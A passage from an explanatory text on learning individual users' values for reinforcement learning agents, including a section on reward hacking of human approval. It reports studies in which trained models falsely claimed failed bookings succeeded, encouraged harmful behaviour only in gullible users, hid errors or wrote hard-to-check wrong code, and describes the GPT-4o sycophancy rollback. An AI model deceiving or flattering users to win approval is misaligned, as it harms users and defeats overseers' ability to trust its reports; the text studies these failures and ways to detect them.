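In the example from Blair and colleagues' 2024 preprint, the system guesses that the user cares whether the agent stays in its own orchard. It then suggests considering whether the agent helps pick up garbage and whether it steals apples. These suggestions fill gaps in the first step, since a handful of typical trajectories may not include any theft.

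The whole dialogue goes into the prompt of a *verbal reward model*, a language model that judges trajectories from the user's own words and examples. The prompt also contains a description of the orchard and the new trajectory, with letters standing for agents, apples and garbage. The model is not trained further, so its only information about this user comes from the conversation. Kwon and colleagues' earlier method also put the user's explanations in a prompt, but without the guesses and suggestions.

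The verbal reward model gives a probability to each of two answers, p₁ for "respectful" and p₀ for "disrespectful". The sixth step uses these to calculate an uncertainty score:

uncertainty = 1 − |p₁ − p₀|

| p₁ | p₀ | Uncertainty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 − 0.10 = 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 − 0.80 = 0.2 | 1 |

The system would ask the user about the first trajectory. If it never asked, both trajectories would earn the same reward, because the final reward is 1 whenever p₁ is larger and 0 otherwise. An agent trained on this reward would have no reason to prefer behaviour the model accepts with high confidence over behaviour it nearly rejected.

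The score is simpler than information gain, so a trajectory that the user can't make up their mind about may keep scoring 0.9 however often the system asks about it. The score can also be low because the model is confident about something nobody has mentioned. For example, it may be 90% sure that an agent blocking a neighbour's path is respectful, so the system won't ask. Only the suggestions in the fourth step, or a lucky choice of example, would then bring the subject up.

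The verbal reward model has the advantage of evaluating a whole trajectory at once. Some participants cared whether the agent picked up garbage before it picked apples, or whether it entered a plot only after the plot's owner had intruded. These rules, like the instruction to alternate apples and eggs, depend on earlier steps, which a flat reward does not take into account.

### Twenty-one people, twelve criteria

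In the first study, 21 people from the University of Waterloo, aged 18 to 39, used the system to define respect. More than half were unfamiliar or very unfamiliar with reinforcement learning. The researchers limited each person to one chance to revise their explanations and one round of questions about uncertain cases. Seven people revised theirs. The dialogue took 16 minutes on average, and everybody then labelled the same 50 trajectories.

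Blair and colleagues identified 12 criteria for respect in the conversations. Staying in one's own plot was the most common, but participants often considered something else more important. One participant used only that criterion, three used seven each, and many ranked their criteria or made one depend on another. Only one pair of participants used the same set. The overlap between two participants, measured as the number of criteria they shared divided by the number that either of them used, averaged 0.357. Two people with three criteria each would score 0.5 if they shared two and 0.2 if they shared one.

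Their labels also agreed only moderately, at 0.336 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Blair and colleagues take this as a sign of real differences in values. The conversations support this interpretation, but the labels alone are weaker evidence because the study reports no test of whether people would label the same trajectory the same way twice.

The second study replaced the orchard with dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed. The car must stay on course or swerve, and people or animals die either way. Nine people from the same university took part. Eight considered the number of deaths, and eight considered whether pedestrians were obeying the traffic signals. They agreed with one another more than the first group had, with an agreement score of 0.460.

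The researchers used 20 of each person's labels to test the reward models:

| Reward model | Respect (balanced accuracy) | Driving dilemmas (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal, with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Verbal, without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everybody's labels | 48% | 77% |

*Balanced accuracy* averages the model's accuracy on respectful trajectories and its accuracy on disrespectful ones. A model that always answers "respectful" scores 50%, even if most trajectories are respectful. The pooled network, trained on 630 labels from 21 people, scored no higher. For respect, one person's explanations of four trajectories were more useful than hundreds of labels from people who meant different things by the word.

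The driving results suggest the opposite. Both verbal models used only six explained examples. The one with reflection did 12 points better, but this isn't strong evidence because the study had nine participants and the model without reflection was close to guessing. A small network trained on 30 of a person's plain choices did much better than either, but its input was a list of 26 numbers that already described how the two outcomes differed, including the kinds of victims and the crossing signal. A network given pictures instead reached 67% when trained on one person's choices. Plain preferences can do very well when somebody has already found the relevant features.

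Labels can also be quicker to collect. At the speed participants labelled the dilemmas, 30 labels would take about seven minutes, compared with more than 18 for the dialogue. In the orchard, about eight minutes of labelling gave 59%, and 16 minutes of conversation gave 68%. Dialogue needs fewer examples but more of the user's time, and it seems worth that time mainly when the criteria are personal and nobody has listed them.

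### From a reward model to an agent

At 68% accuracy, the verbal reward model still misjudged roughly a third of the behaviour. Newer language models might do better. The 2025 paper names GPT-3.5 as its model, while the 2024 preprint names GPT-4 Turbo for the guesses and suggestions, and both are several generations old by 2026. The participants, mostly in their twenties and all from one university, may find it easier than others to argue about definitions in writing.

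More seriously, Blair and colleagues never trained an agent on these reward models. They point to Kwon and colleagues' finding that agents' performance roughly matched the accuracy of the labels they learned from. That finding came from small text games, and the robots that Tien and colleagues trained show that it can fail badly elsewhere. An orchard agent could likewise find behaviour that the verbal model rewards but the user has never seen. Blair and colleagues suggest alternating between training the agent and asking the user about its mistakes, which would help.

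Querying a language model about every new trajectory would also add a lot of computation to training. The language model could instead write reward code at the end of the dialogue, but the code would again contain hidden guesses.

### Clarifying a value or planting one

A system that suggests other things to consider may change what people care about, and interviews after the orchard study show that this sometimes happened. Many participants started with a simple idea of respect, such as keeping to one's own plot, and ended with a more elaborate one. For several of them, seeing an example that challenged their first idea contributed to the change. Five also said the system's guesses or suggestions affected their definition. Two of these said the suggestions helped them narrow down what to consider, which sounds like clarification. Two others had begun to think about respect in ways that hadn't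 occurred to them before, which could be discovery or persuasion. Another participant heard the suggestions and kept their original view.

The accuracy figures can't show whether the dialogue drew out the user's existing values or changed them. If the system persuaded a user that clearing garbage is part of respect, the user's later labels would follow this new criterion, and a model that had read the whole conversation would predict them better than one that hadn't. The same nine-point gain would appear if the user had always cared about garbage and the system had only helped them say so. Participants did all their labelling after the dialogue, so there are no earlier labels to compare with.

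Two findings suggest that the system did not simply replace people's values with its own. First, users' criteria remained very different even though they all talked to the same system, which would be surprising if it pushed everyone towards one definition. Second, reflection seemed to help in the driving study even though only one of the nine participants went back to revise their explanations. Some participants told the interviewers that their rules had stayed the same, so the dialogue probably improved how they expressed their views rather than the views themselves. Neither finding is conclusive, because the suggestions depended on what each user had already said, and a user could change their mind without repeating the examples.

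Preference construction makes the question harder to answer because the user may have had no earlier preference for the system to distort. Two fairer questions are whether the user would still hold the new view a week later, and whether they would have reached it after hearing different suggestions. An experiment could test both by randomly assigning users to a system that suggests they consider either garbage or blocked paths, then comparing their labels immediately and after a delay. If the labels mostly followed the suggestions, the system would be planting values.

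Until someone runs such a test, it seems safest to let users state their own criteria before they hear any others, as this system does, and to suggest considerations that favor opposing choices. A system also shouldn't press users for a criterion they don't have, since one participant in the driving study relied on "vibes" for three or four of the hardest dilemmas.

### Robots that explain their own priorities

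In these dialogues the user does most of the explaining. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which the robots explain themselves too. Three robot scouts cross an unknown map while a human commander watches. The team's goals are to save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore the map and collect gold. The commander knows how important each goal is, as percentages that add up to 100, and the scouts start by assuming 25% for each. In every round, each scout proposes a route, and the commander accepts or rejects it.

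The scouts learn from the replies in two ways. First, they apply a version of the Bradley-Terry formula to each proposal, which compares the outcomes with and without the proposal according to the commander's own priorities. Suppose a scout proposes a detour that would gain four units of gold and lose four units of time. If the scouts estimate the importance of gold and time at 25% each, the gain and loss cancel out, so they expect the commander to accept half the time. If the commander rejects the detour, an update with a step size of 0.05 lowers the estimated importance of gold to 15% and raises that of time to 35%.

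Second, the scouts assume that the commander is trying to teach them. The commander can accept or reject each of three proposals, which gives eight possible replies, and a helpful commander would pick the one that moves the scouts' estimate closest to the truth. The scouts therefore compare the reply they received with the other possible replies, and adjust their estimate further in the direction that distinguishes that reply from the others. People draw similar conclusions in conversation. If someone asks for warm coffee, they probably don't want it hot, because they could have asked for hot coffee.

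The scouts propose the plan that looks best under their current estimate of the commander's values. They don't ask the most informative question, because asking about something very uncertain could make them seem unreliable and would reveal little about what they believe. If all three scouts ignore the suspicious devices, the commander can see that they have underestimated how much that goal matters.

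Yuan and colleagues assigned students to three groups and analysed 45 people from each. One group saw only the proposals. The second also got a brief reason, for example that a route was among the best for saving time. The third got a fuller explanation that also covered the costs, such as less exploration, and how the scouts' priorities had changed. The learning algorithm was the same for everyone. At the end, the rank correlation between the scouts' estimate and the true priorities was 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones. If no goals were tied, these figures mean that the scouts ordered 60%, 70% and 75% of pairs of goals correctly.

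Since only the explanations differed, the improvement must have come from better replies. A commander who knows that a scout is trying to save time can reject its proposal for that reason, rather than because the route looks odd. Full explanations did not significantly change what the scouts learned compared with brief ones, but they did help people understand the scouts' priorities. Trust in the scouts did not differ significantly between the groups. One sentence of explanation may therefore be enough for teaching a robot, but a user who wants to check what it has learned may benefit from more detail.

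However, the commanders didn't have to construct any preferences, because the researchers gave them the percentages and kept them on the screen. The study therefore measured how well people communicate priorities they can already see. Combining the two approaches seems promising, with a dialogue to work out what the user values and short explanations to show what the robot has understood.

### Starting from common norms

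Conversation is slow, and users shouldn't have to explain that robots mustn't hit people. An agent can start with a *normative prior*, a model of what a society generally considers acceptable, before it meets the user. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) takes its prior from Goofus and Gallant, an American children's comic in which Gallant always behaves well and Goofus badly. A language model trained on the comic's text classifies descriptions of behaviour as proper or improper. Earlier work reported an accuracy of up to 90% on the comic itself.

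Al Nahian and colleagues put agents in three text-based worlds, two of which show how the prior can conflict with a task. A superhero can stop a bank robbery faster by beating up an informant than by doing him a favour. A post office clerk earns reward for stamping forms and loses some of it by stopping to help customers. They tried two kinds of method. One multiplied the task reward by a score for how proper the action was. The other left the task reward unchanged and used the score to adjust the agent's choice of action, a form of policy shaping.

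Neither reward multiplication nor policy shaping was best in both settings. Multiplying the reward worked better for the superhero, who almost always took the decent route, but it produced almost no helping in the post office. Helping a customer earns no task reward, and multiplying zero by a high score still gives zero, so a clerk who helps gives up reward and gets none in return. Policy shaping produced a helpful clerk, but that clerk collected only about 40% of the highest task score.

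The classifier was also sensitive to wording. People recruited online had written three descriptions of each action, and with one set the superhero switched to a mixture of decent and violent actions. Averaged over the descriptions, the classifier rated "shoot robbers" as more proper than improper and "go south" as the reverse, though the comic it was trained on, about well-behaved children, has little bearing on either action.

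Even a perfect classifier of common norms would not capture a particular user's norms. The comic reflects what one Western society expected of children at the time, and the orchard study found 12 criteria for respect among 21 people at one university. A prior is most useful as a default for things nearly everyone agrees on, and the user can correct it in conversation.

### Steering an agent that has already learned its task

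Al Nahian and colleagues' agents use the prior during training, so a user who changes their mind would have to wait for a new agent. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, leave the trained agent as it is and adjust its choices while it acts. They use a set of text games in which other people have marked actions as deception, killing, stealing and so on. For each of these attributes, a separate classifier reads the current scene and estimates whether each available action has it. The system turns the estimates into probabilities that favour actions without the attribute, then mixes them with the agent's own:

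new probability = (1 − α) × agent's probability + α × classifier's probability

The setting α runs from 0, where the agent acts as trained, to 1, where only the classifier determines its actions. In one scene, the agent stands over a wounded man and can break his neck or take his supplies and leave him alive. Suppose the agent would kill him with probability 90% and the classifier gives killing him a probability of 5%. The mixture gives 47.5% at α = 0.5 and 22% at α = 0.8. Multiplying the two probabilities for each action and rescaling, as Griffith and colleagues do, would give 32%. A weighted average therefore can't rule out an action the agent is very likely to take unless α is close to 1.

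Mujtaba and colleagues tested the method on ten games. In the table below, points are percentages of those available, and the other figures are scaled so that an agent acting at random scores 100. The figures for killing and deception each come from agents steered away from only that attribute, and the last column averages over agents steered on different attributes.

| Agent | Points | Killing | Deception | All violations |
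|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 142 | 162 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 101 | 79 | 100 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9 | 50 | 65 | 95 |
| Trained with a penalty for harm | 27.7 | 102 | 98 | 106 |

Steering greatly reduced the chosen attribute but also lowered the agent's score. The agent lost almost half its points at α = 0.5 and scored no better than a random player at α = 1. An agent trained with a penalty for harm had nearly as few violations overall as the agent steered at α = 0.5 and kept most of its points. Run-time steering makes more sense when retraining is impractical, or when the user wants to change one particular behaviour now and perhaps reverse it later.

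A non-expert could plausibly use such a control, since it only requires choosing an attribute and moving a slider, but they would need to see the side effects. Across the steered agents, less killing tended to go with more deception, probably because lying is often the alternative to violence in the games. The method gives every chosen attribute equal weight, so users can't express that they mind killing far more than lying. The slider also works in both directions, and when the researchers reversed it on the agents trained to avoid harm, violations rose again, in some cases almost to the level of agents trained only for points.

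No users took part in these experiments, and the attributes reflect how the people who labelled the games understood them. A person who thinks it respectful to enter a neighbour's orchard to clear away garbage would not want an agent steered away from all trespassing. A verbal reward model could in principle supply that person's own definition, but it scores a trajectory after it has happened, while steering needs a score for every possible next action before the agent acts.

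## When the agent learns to win approval

A user's approval is a useful guide because people mostly approve of behaviour they like, but they can only judge what they notice. If approval is the reward, behaviour that only looks good earns as much as behaviour that is good, and training favours whichever is easier to produce, which is a form of reward hacking. In the earlier cases of causal confusion, the reward model learned the wrong reason from correct answers. Here it can predict the user's answers perfectly and still be wrong, because the answers themselves are mistaken. Approval is least reliable when the user can't check the agent's work, for example when the agent is in another room or gives advice whose results take months to appear.

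### A camera that misses the laptop

Suppose the user watches the coffee-carrying arm through a camera that doesn't show the far side of the table, where the laptop is. The arm can take the wide detour, which stays in view and carries a penalty of 14 points under the user's weights. It can also move out of view, cross over the laptop and reach the coaster four steps sooner, which carries a penalty of 18 points.

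The user sees only that the arm disappeared and came back. They think there is a 25% chance that it crossed the laptop and a 75% chance that it found a clear path, which would have cost 10 points. Their estimate is

0.25 × (−18) + 0.75 × (−10) = −12.

The hidden route therefore looks 2 points better than the detour, although it is 4 points worse. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the user would prefer the hidden route 88% of the time, and a reward model trained on these answers would teach the arm to cross the laptop where the user can't see, even if the arm has no intention to deceive.

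In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse such cases in general. They assume that the user forms a belief about what happened from what they saw, and judges a trajectory by its expected return under that belief. If a given trajectory always looks the same to the user, and the user answers unlimited comparisons, standard preference learning leads to the policy that looks best to the user. They compare this policy with the one that is actually best and define two faults.

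A policy shows *deceptive inflation* when the user overestimates it by more than they overestimate the best policy, and it looks better as a result. The hidden route is an example, since the user overestimates it by 6 points and does not overestimate the detour.

*Overjustification* means giving up real value to avoid being underestimated. Suppose somebody has moved the laptop, so the short path is clear and loses only 10 points. A wary user who thinks there is a 75% chance that the arm crossed the laptop will estimate the short path's score at −16. The arm therefore learns to take the detour in front of the camera, which wastes four steps. Making the user more suspicious therefore does not fully solve the problem.

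Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that looks best is not actually the best, it must have at least one of these faults. In their examples, an agent that installs software may learn to hide error messages, or to fill the log with detail that the user would rather not read. The proof assumes that the user weighs the possibilities consistently and makes only random mistakes, so real people may be easier to mislead.

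### Evaluators who missed more errors

Some evidence of the problem comes from a 2017 case, cited by Lang and colleagues, in which evaluators misinterpreted the movement of a simulated robot hand. The larger studies concern language models, which developers often train with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes errors harder to spot. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew whether an output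 came from before or after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model trained for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

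Correctness barely improved. The trained models' arguments were more consistent and included invented statistics, so their mistakes were harder to see. Their incorrect programs were less readable and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. Inattention doesn't explain the result, because evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training.

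However, the training had serious flaws. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports that the code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passages. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models had no basis for scoring its answers on correctness. In the paper's reproduction, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

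Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the general reward model with a newer language model, step-by-step reasoning and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they kept the newer model but restored the missing-text problem, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall. They didn't retrain models for the other two settings or repeat the human evaluations, but they found that the programming task cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and that its limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

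The evaluators did accept more errors from the models that Wen and colleagues trained, but this is weak evidence of how often ordinary training has that effect. The flawed setup is closer to the camera example, in which the judge sees only part of the scene. The correction suggests that training can lead to honest answers when the agent has enough information to answer correctly and the judge has enough to tell whether it did.

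### Different treatment for susceptible users

Wen and colleagues' evaluators were anonymous to the model, but a personal agent has information about the user whose approval it needs. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied how training affects a model that has such information. They took a language model that had already had safety training, collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its conversations, retrained it on those ratings, and repeated the process.

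In one setting, a user asks a chatbot for help with a booking, and the booking tool fails. The user can't see the error and tends to give negative feedback if the chatbot mentions it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In another setting, users talk about harmful temptations such as drug use, and some give positive feedback when the chatbot encourages them. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

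The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second setting susceptible, by giving them background descriptions that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these users while still giving the others appropriate advice. A developer who looked only at average behaviour could easily miss this.

Language models played all of these users, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harm. The experiments therefore show what training on exploitable feedback can produce, but not how common such feedback is. Williams and colleagues expect the effects to be worse in models adapted to a single user. A household robot learns from only one user, but that user may be easier to satisfy when tired. If the user approved of a false "all done" only late at night, the robot could learn to make the false claim only then.

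### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A related problem affected real users of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to the chatbot's GPT-4o model on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning overly agreeable. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

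According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift. It calls this an early assessment and does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The ratings also carry useful information, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

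OpenAI's update did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it before the launch liked it. But that trial relied on ratings, preferences and usage, so it measured much the same approval that had helped train the model. Some expert testers had said the behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

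OpenAI said it would add such tests and let behavioural problems block a launch even when user trials look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published a few days earlier, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. These statements of intent don't establish how well the new process works.

### Rating after the consequences

Users can often judge advice better once they know how it turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore delays the rating until after the consequences. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so a language model simulates what the user would decide and what would happen next. The evaluator sees the simulated outcome before giving feedback.

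The main test is an online shop in which a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. Only the chatbot can see their full specifications. The customer's true benefit from the conversation is

- −1 if they buy a product that doesn't meet their requirement,
- 0 if they buy nothing,
- the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price they paid, if they buy a suitable one.

Someone who pays $500 when a suitable product costs $400 would score 0.8.

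When Liang and colleagues trained the chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the average benefit fell below zero, meaning that customers would, on average, have done better to buy nothing. When the ratings came after the simulated outcome, both measures improved and the average benefit became positive. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the products had. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the one trained on the later ratings said that none did.

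A language model played the customers and evaluators during training, but training with hindsight also improved both the objective outcome and satisfaction in an online study with people. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the chatbot's claims can't influence it. For example, a chatbot can raise a customer's hopes for a television, but this doesn't change the resolution the customer finds when using it in the simulation.

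Hindsight would help less with the coffee arm if its mistakes rarely caused harm. Suppose that one crossing in 50 spills coffee on the laptop. After the other 49, the user finds a dry laptop and a hot drink, and approves. A simulator could show them the spill, but only if it included the arm's path over the laptop and how often crossings cause spills. Users would also need to see some failures that hadn't happened yet, or they would reward risky crossings that happened to go well.

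### Helping the user to check

A second camera would solve the problem in the original example because the user would see the crossing, value it at −18 and prefer the detour. If full views are too expensive to use every time, Lang and colleagues suggest combining some judgements based on full views with others based on partial views.

The learning algorithm can also account for what the user couldn't see. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small versions of the software task, using a simulated user whose beliefs they knew. The adjusted algorithm found the best policy in three versions, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. The ordinary method found it in none. A real system would have to estimate the user's beliefs.

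Even a perfect estimate can leave it unclear how the user values each path. In the camera example, comparisons show that the user values "disappeared and came back" at −12 on average. That average fits −18 for a crossing and −10 for a clear path, but also 0 for a crossing and −16 for a clear path. If the camera never shows the laptop, more comparisons of the same kind can't distinguish the two pairs, and an arm that wrongly settled on the second would cross the laptop every time.

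Other software can help the user find faults, for example by criticising the agent's work, arguing the opposite case, writing test cases or splitting a task into smaller parts. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of such aids have not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. In their programming task, the evaluators' own tests often failed to catch mistakes, perhaps because training had rewarded programs for passing similar simple tests. This suggests that a check is more trustworthy if the agent hasn't trained against it.

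Williams and colleagues had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming success but more often steered users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the conversations about temptations.

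A user could also ask the agent what it did out of view. But if the agent earns approval for its answer, a reassuring answer becomes another way to win approval. The answer would have to reflect what the agent registered about the scene, and Lang and colleagues describe extracting this information as an unsolved problem.

### Approval as evidence about a hidden goal

An *assistance game* changes what the agent is trying to maximise. The user and the agent act in the same environment and share one reward function, but only the user knows its details, such as how much the laptop matters. The agent has to infer them from what the user does. It is not rewarded for approval, and treats it only as evidence about the shared reward function, much as inverse reward design treats a written reward.

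Suppose that the arm starts with a 60% probability that its user minds it crossing the laptop. A user who sees something they dislike approves 10% of the time, and otherwise they approve 90% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives these results:

| What the arm does and how the user replies | Probability of this reply if the user minds | Probability of this reply if they don't | Updated probability that they mind |
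|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses in view, user approves | 0.1 | 0.9 | 14% |
| Crosses in view, user disapproves | 0.9 | 0.1 | 93% |
| Crosses out of view, user approves | 0.9 | 0.9 | 60% |

The arm gains nothing by hiding the crossing, because the user would be just as likely to approve either way. With a 60% chance that the user minds, it expects a crossing to be worth 0.6 × (−18) + 0.4 × (−10) = −14.8, so it takes the detour at −14. If it knew whether the user minds, it would take the detour when they do and the short route when they don't, for an average of −12.4. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the user loses less than 1.6 points from the interruption.

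These results depend on an accurate model of the user. If the arm wrongly assumed that the user could see the whole table, it would interpret approval of the hidden crossing the same way as in the first row. Its estimate of the probability that the user minds would drop to 14%, and it would start crossing the laptop. An assistance game removes the agent's incentive to win undeserved approval, but an agent with a wrong model of the user can still misinterpret such approval when it gets it.

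Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, made the approach work on a much larger problem than before. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, while theirs has about 10⁴⁰⁰. A person builds a house with an assistant in a version of the block-building game Minecraft, but only the person can see the plan. Each correct change to a block earns both players 1 point, and each incorrect change loses them 1.

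The method extends AlphaZero, a system that learned to play Go and chess by looking ahead through possible moves:

1. A neural network looks at everything both players have done. It predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next.
2. A search uses these predictions to estimate the results of different sequences of actions, and the assistant picks an action accordingly.
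3. After a batch of play, the system compares the predictions with the actual plan and the person's actual actions, and trains the network to make better ones.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant with a simulated person based on recordings of five people. They added some planning to the simulated person because it built houses too slowly when it only imitated the recordings. With this simulated partner, the trained assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the partner's actions from 245 to 179. In earlier tests, an assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm had barely helped. It couldn't yet tell where blocks belonged, so most of its attempts lost points and it learned to build almost nothing.

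Sixteen people then each built one house five times, first for practice, then once alone and once with each of three assistants. The order of the last four rounds varied, and participants weren't told which assistant was which.

| Assistant | Average helpfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Trained to imitate an expert human assistant | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Expert human | 4.0 |

Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Its response to corrections also impressed them. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, for instance, it removed others like them. It used a small correction as evidence about the whole plan, without anyone giving it a rating.

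The study did not test whether assistance games prevent deception. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the structure of these games removes the incentive to deceive, but they did not compare their assistant with one fully trained on human feedback, and the blocks were in plain view. Training also relied on finished house plans, which supplied the true reward. Nobody has such a plan for a user's idea of respect or carefulness. For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues propose a language model that is given the task and evaluates the result, but an agent might learn to fool that model too.

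### Signs of approval-seeking

Some signs are visible to a user at home, while others require records that only a developer is likely to have.

| Sign | Who could notice it | Where it has appeared |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports success when the task has failed | The user, by checking the result | The booking task of Williams and colleagues |
| Work that seemed good at first disappoints later | The user | The shopping chatbot of Liang and colleagues |
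| The agent spends extra time making its work visible | The user | The overly detailed logs described by Lang and colleagues |
| Approval rises while an independent measure of success does not | The developer | The question-answering and programming tasks of Wen and colleagues |
| Incorrect work becomes harder to read or check | Both | The programs in the same study |
| The agent treats users differently depending on how easily they are persuaded | The developer, by changing only the description of the user | The 2% experiment of Williams and colleagues |
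| Careful testers feel uneasy although the scores are good | The developer | The GPT-4o update, according to OpenAI |

Good scores on general tests are weak evidence that an agent is harmless. Williams and colleagues' harmful models often scored about the same as the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and the extra safety examples improved the scores without fixing the behaviour. The agent's own explanation may not help either. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, it almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user. They recommend inspecting conversations like those the model trained on, because that is where it learned which users would reward the harm.

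## Testing whether the policy matches the person

A personal agent needs a test built from its own user's judgements. A sensible procedure for the coffee-carrying arm has six steps:

1. Before training, set aside some of the trips the user has judged and keep them out of the training data.
2. Check whether the learned reward ranks these trips as the user did.
3. Train a new policy on the reward, starting from scratch.
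4. Let the user watch the policy in ordinary situations and then in altered ones, for example with the laptop moved.
5. Describe a new situation and ask the user what the arm will do there, before showing them.
6. Some weeks later, ask the user to judge some of the same trips again.

The second step needs no training run, but it can miss serious faults, so the later steps are still necessary. The user only has to judge, watch and predict, while someone else has to set up the comparison and the training.

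### Comparing two rankings

For the second step, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. It compares a person's ranking of trajectories with the ranking that a reward function produces, one pair at a time:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. Without ties, the formula becomes (P − Q) / (P + Q). A result of 1 means agreement on every pair, and −1 means disagreement on every pair.

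Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose reward is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A fourth option is a risky trip, which ends safely nine times out of ten and in a crash otherwise. Its expected reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. Their ranking matches the reward's on the other five of the six pairs of options, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

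The formula weights all pairs equally, although this single disagreement could send a car on a trip with a 10% chance of crashing. It therefore makes sense to read the list of disagreements as well as the score.

The coefficient requires only a ranking of trajectories, so nobody has to know the true reward. Doubling every reward doesn't change the coefficient. Forms of reward shaping that provably preserve the best policies don't change it either, as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same situation.

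A short ranking can be enough to test a reward. On the Hungry Thirsty grid, Muslimani and colleagues scored 54 rewards with rankings of various lengths and compared the results with scores based on 1,200 trajectories. The correlation averaged 0.83 for 12 trajectories, 0.93 for 25 and 0.98 for 100. The trajectories have to vary in quality, because if a user ranks only good ones, the test can't reveal a reward's mistakes about bad ones. The researchers took theirs from partly trained agents and chose four each with low, medium and high returns.

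### Practitioners with and without the score

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people who work on reinforcement learning. Each participant saw two rewards for Hungry Thirsty at a time and picked the one that better matched a domain expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. Participants made four such choices under each of three conditions. A reward counted as the better of the two if agents trained on it spent more steps without hunger.

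| Information shown with the ranking | Better reward chosen | Reported workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| The two rewards | 65% | 3.19 |
| The rewards and their coefficients | 93% | 1.96 |
| The rewards, their coefficients and a chart of the two rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

With the rewards alone, 55% of participants did no better than chance. Three participants always chose correctly without the coefficient. Most participants liked the version with the chart best because they could see which trajectories had inaccurate rewards. Two liked the version with only the coefficient least.

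The second study, in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, used a harder task. Another 11 practitioners tuned eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Five saw the total reward their current weights gave each clip in a set of pairs, and the other six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the first group's final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts, compared with 63% for the second group. Average workload was 4.1 out of 7 in the first group and 2.8 in the second.

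Both differences were statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. The 20% comes from one participant, whose agent landed on the pad 99% of the time, while the other four agents in that group never did. In the group that saw the coefficient, three agents landed at least 99% of the time, two landed less often and one never landed.

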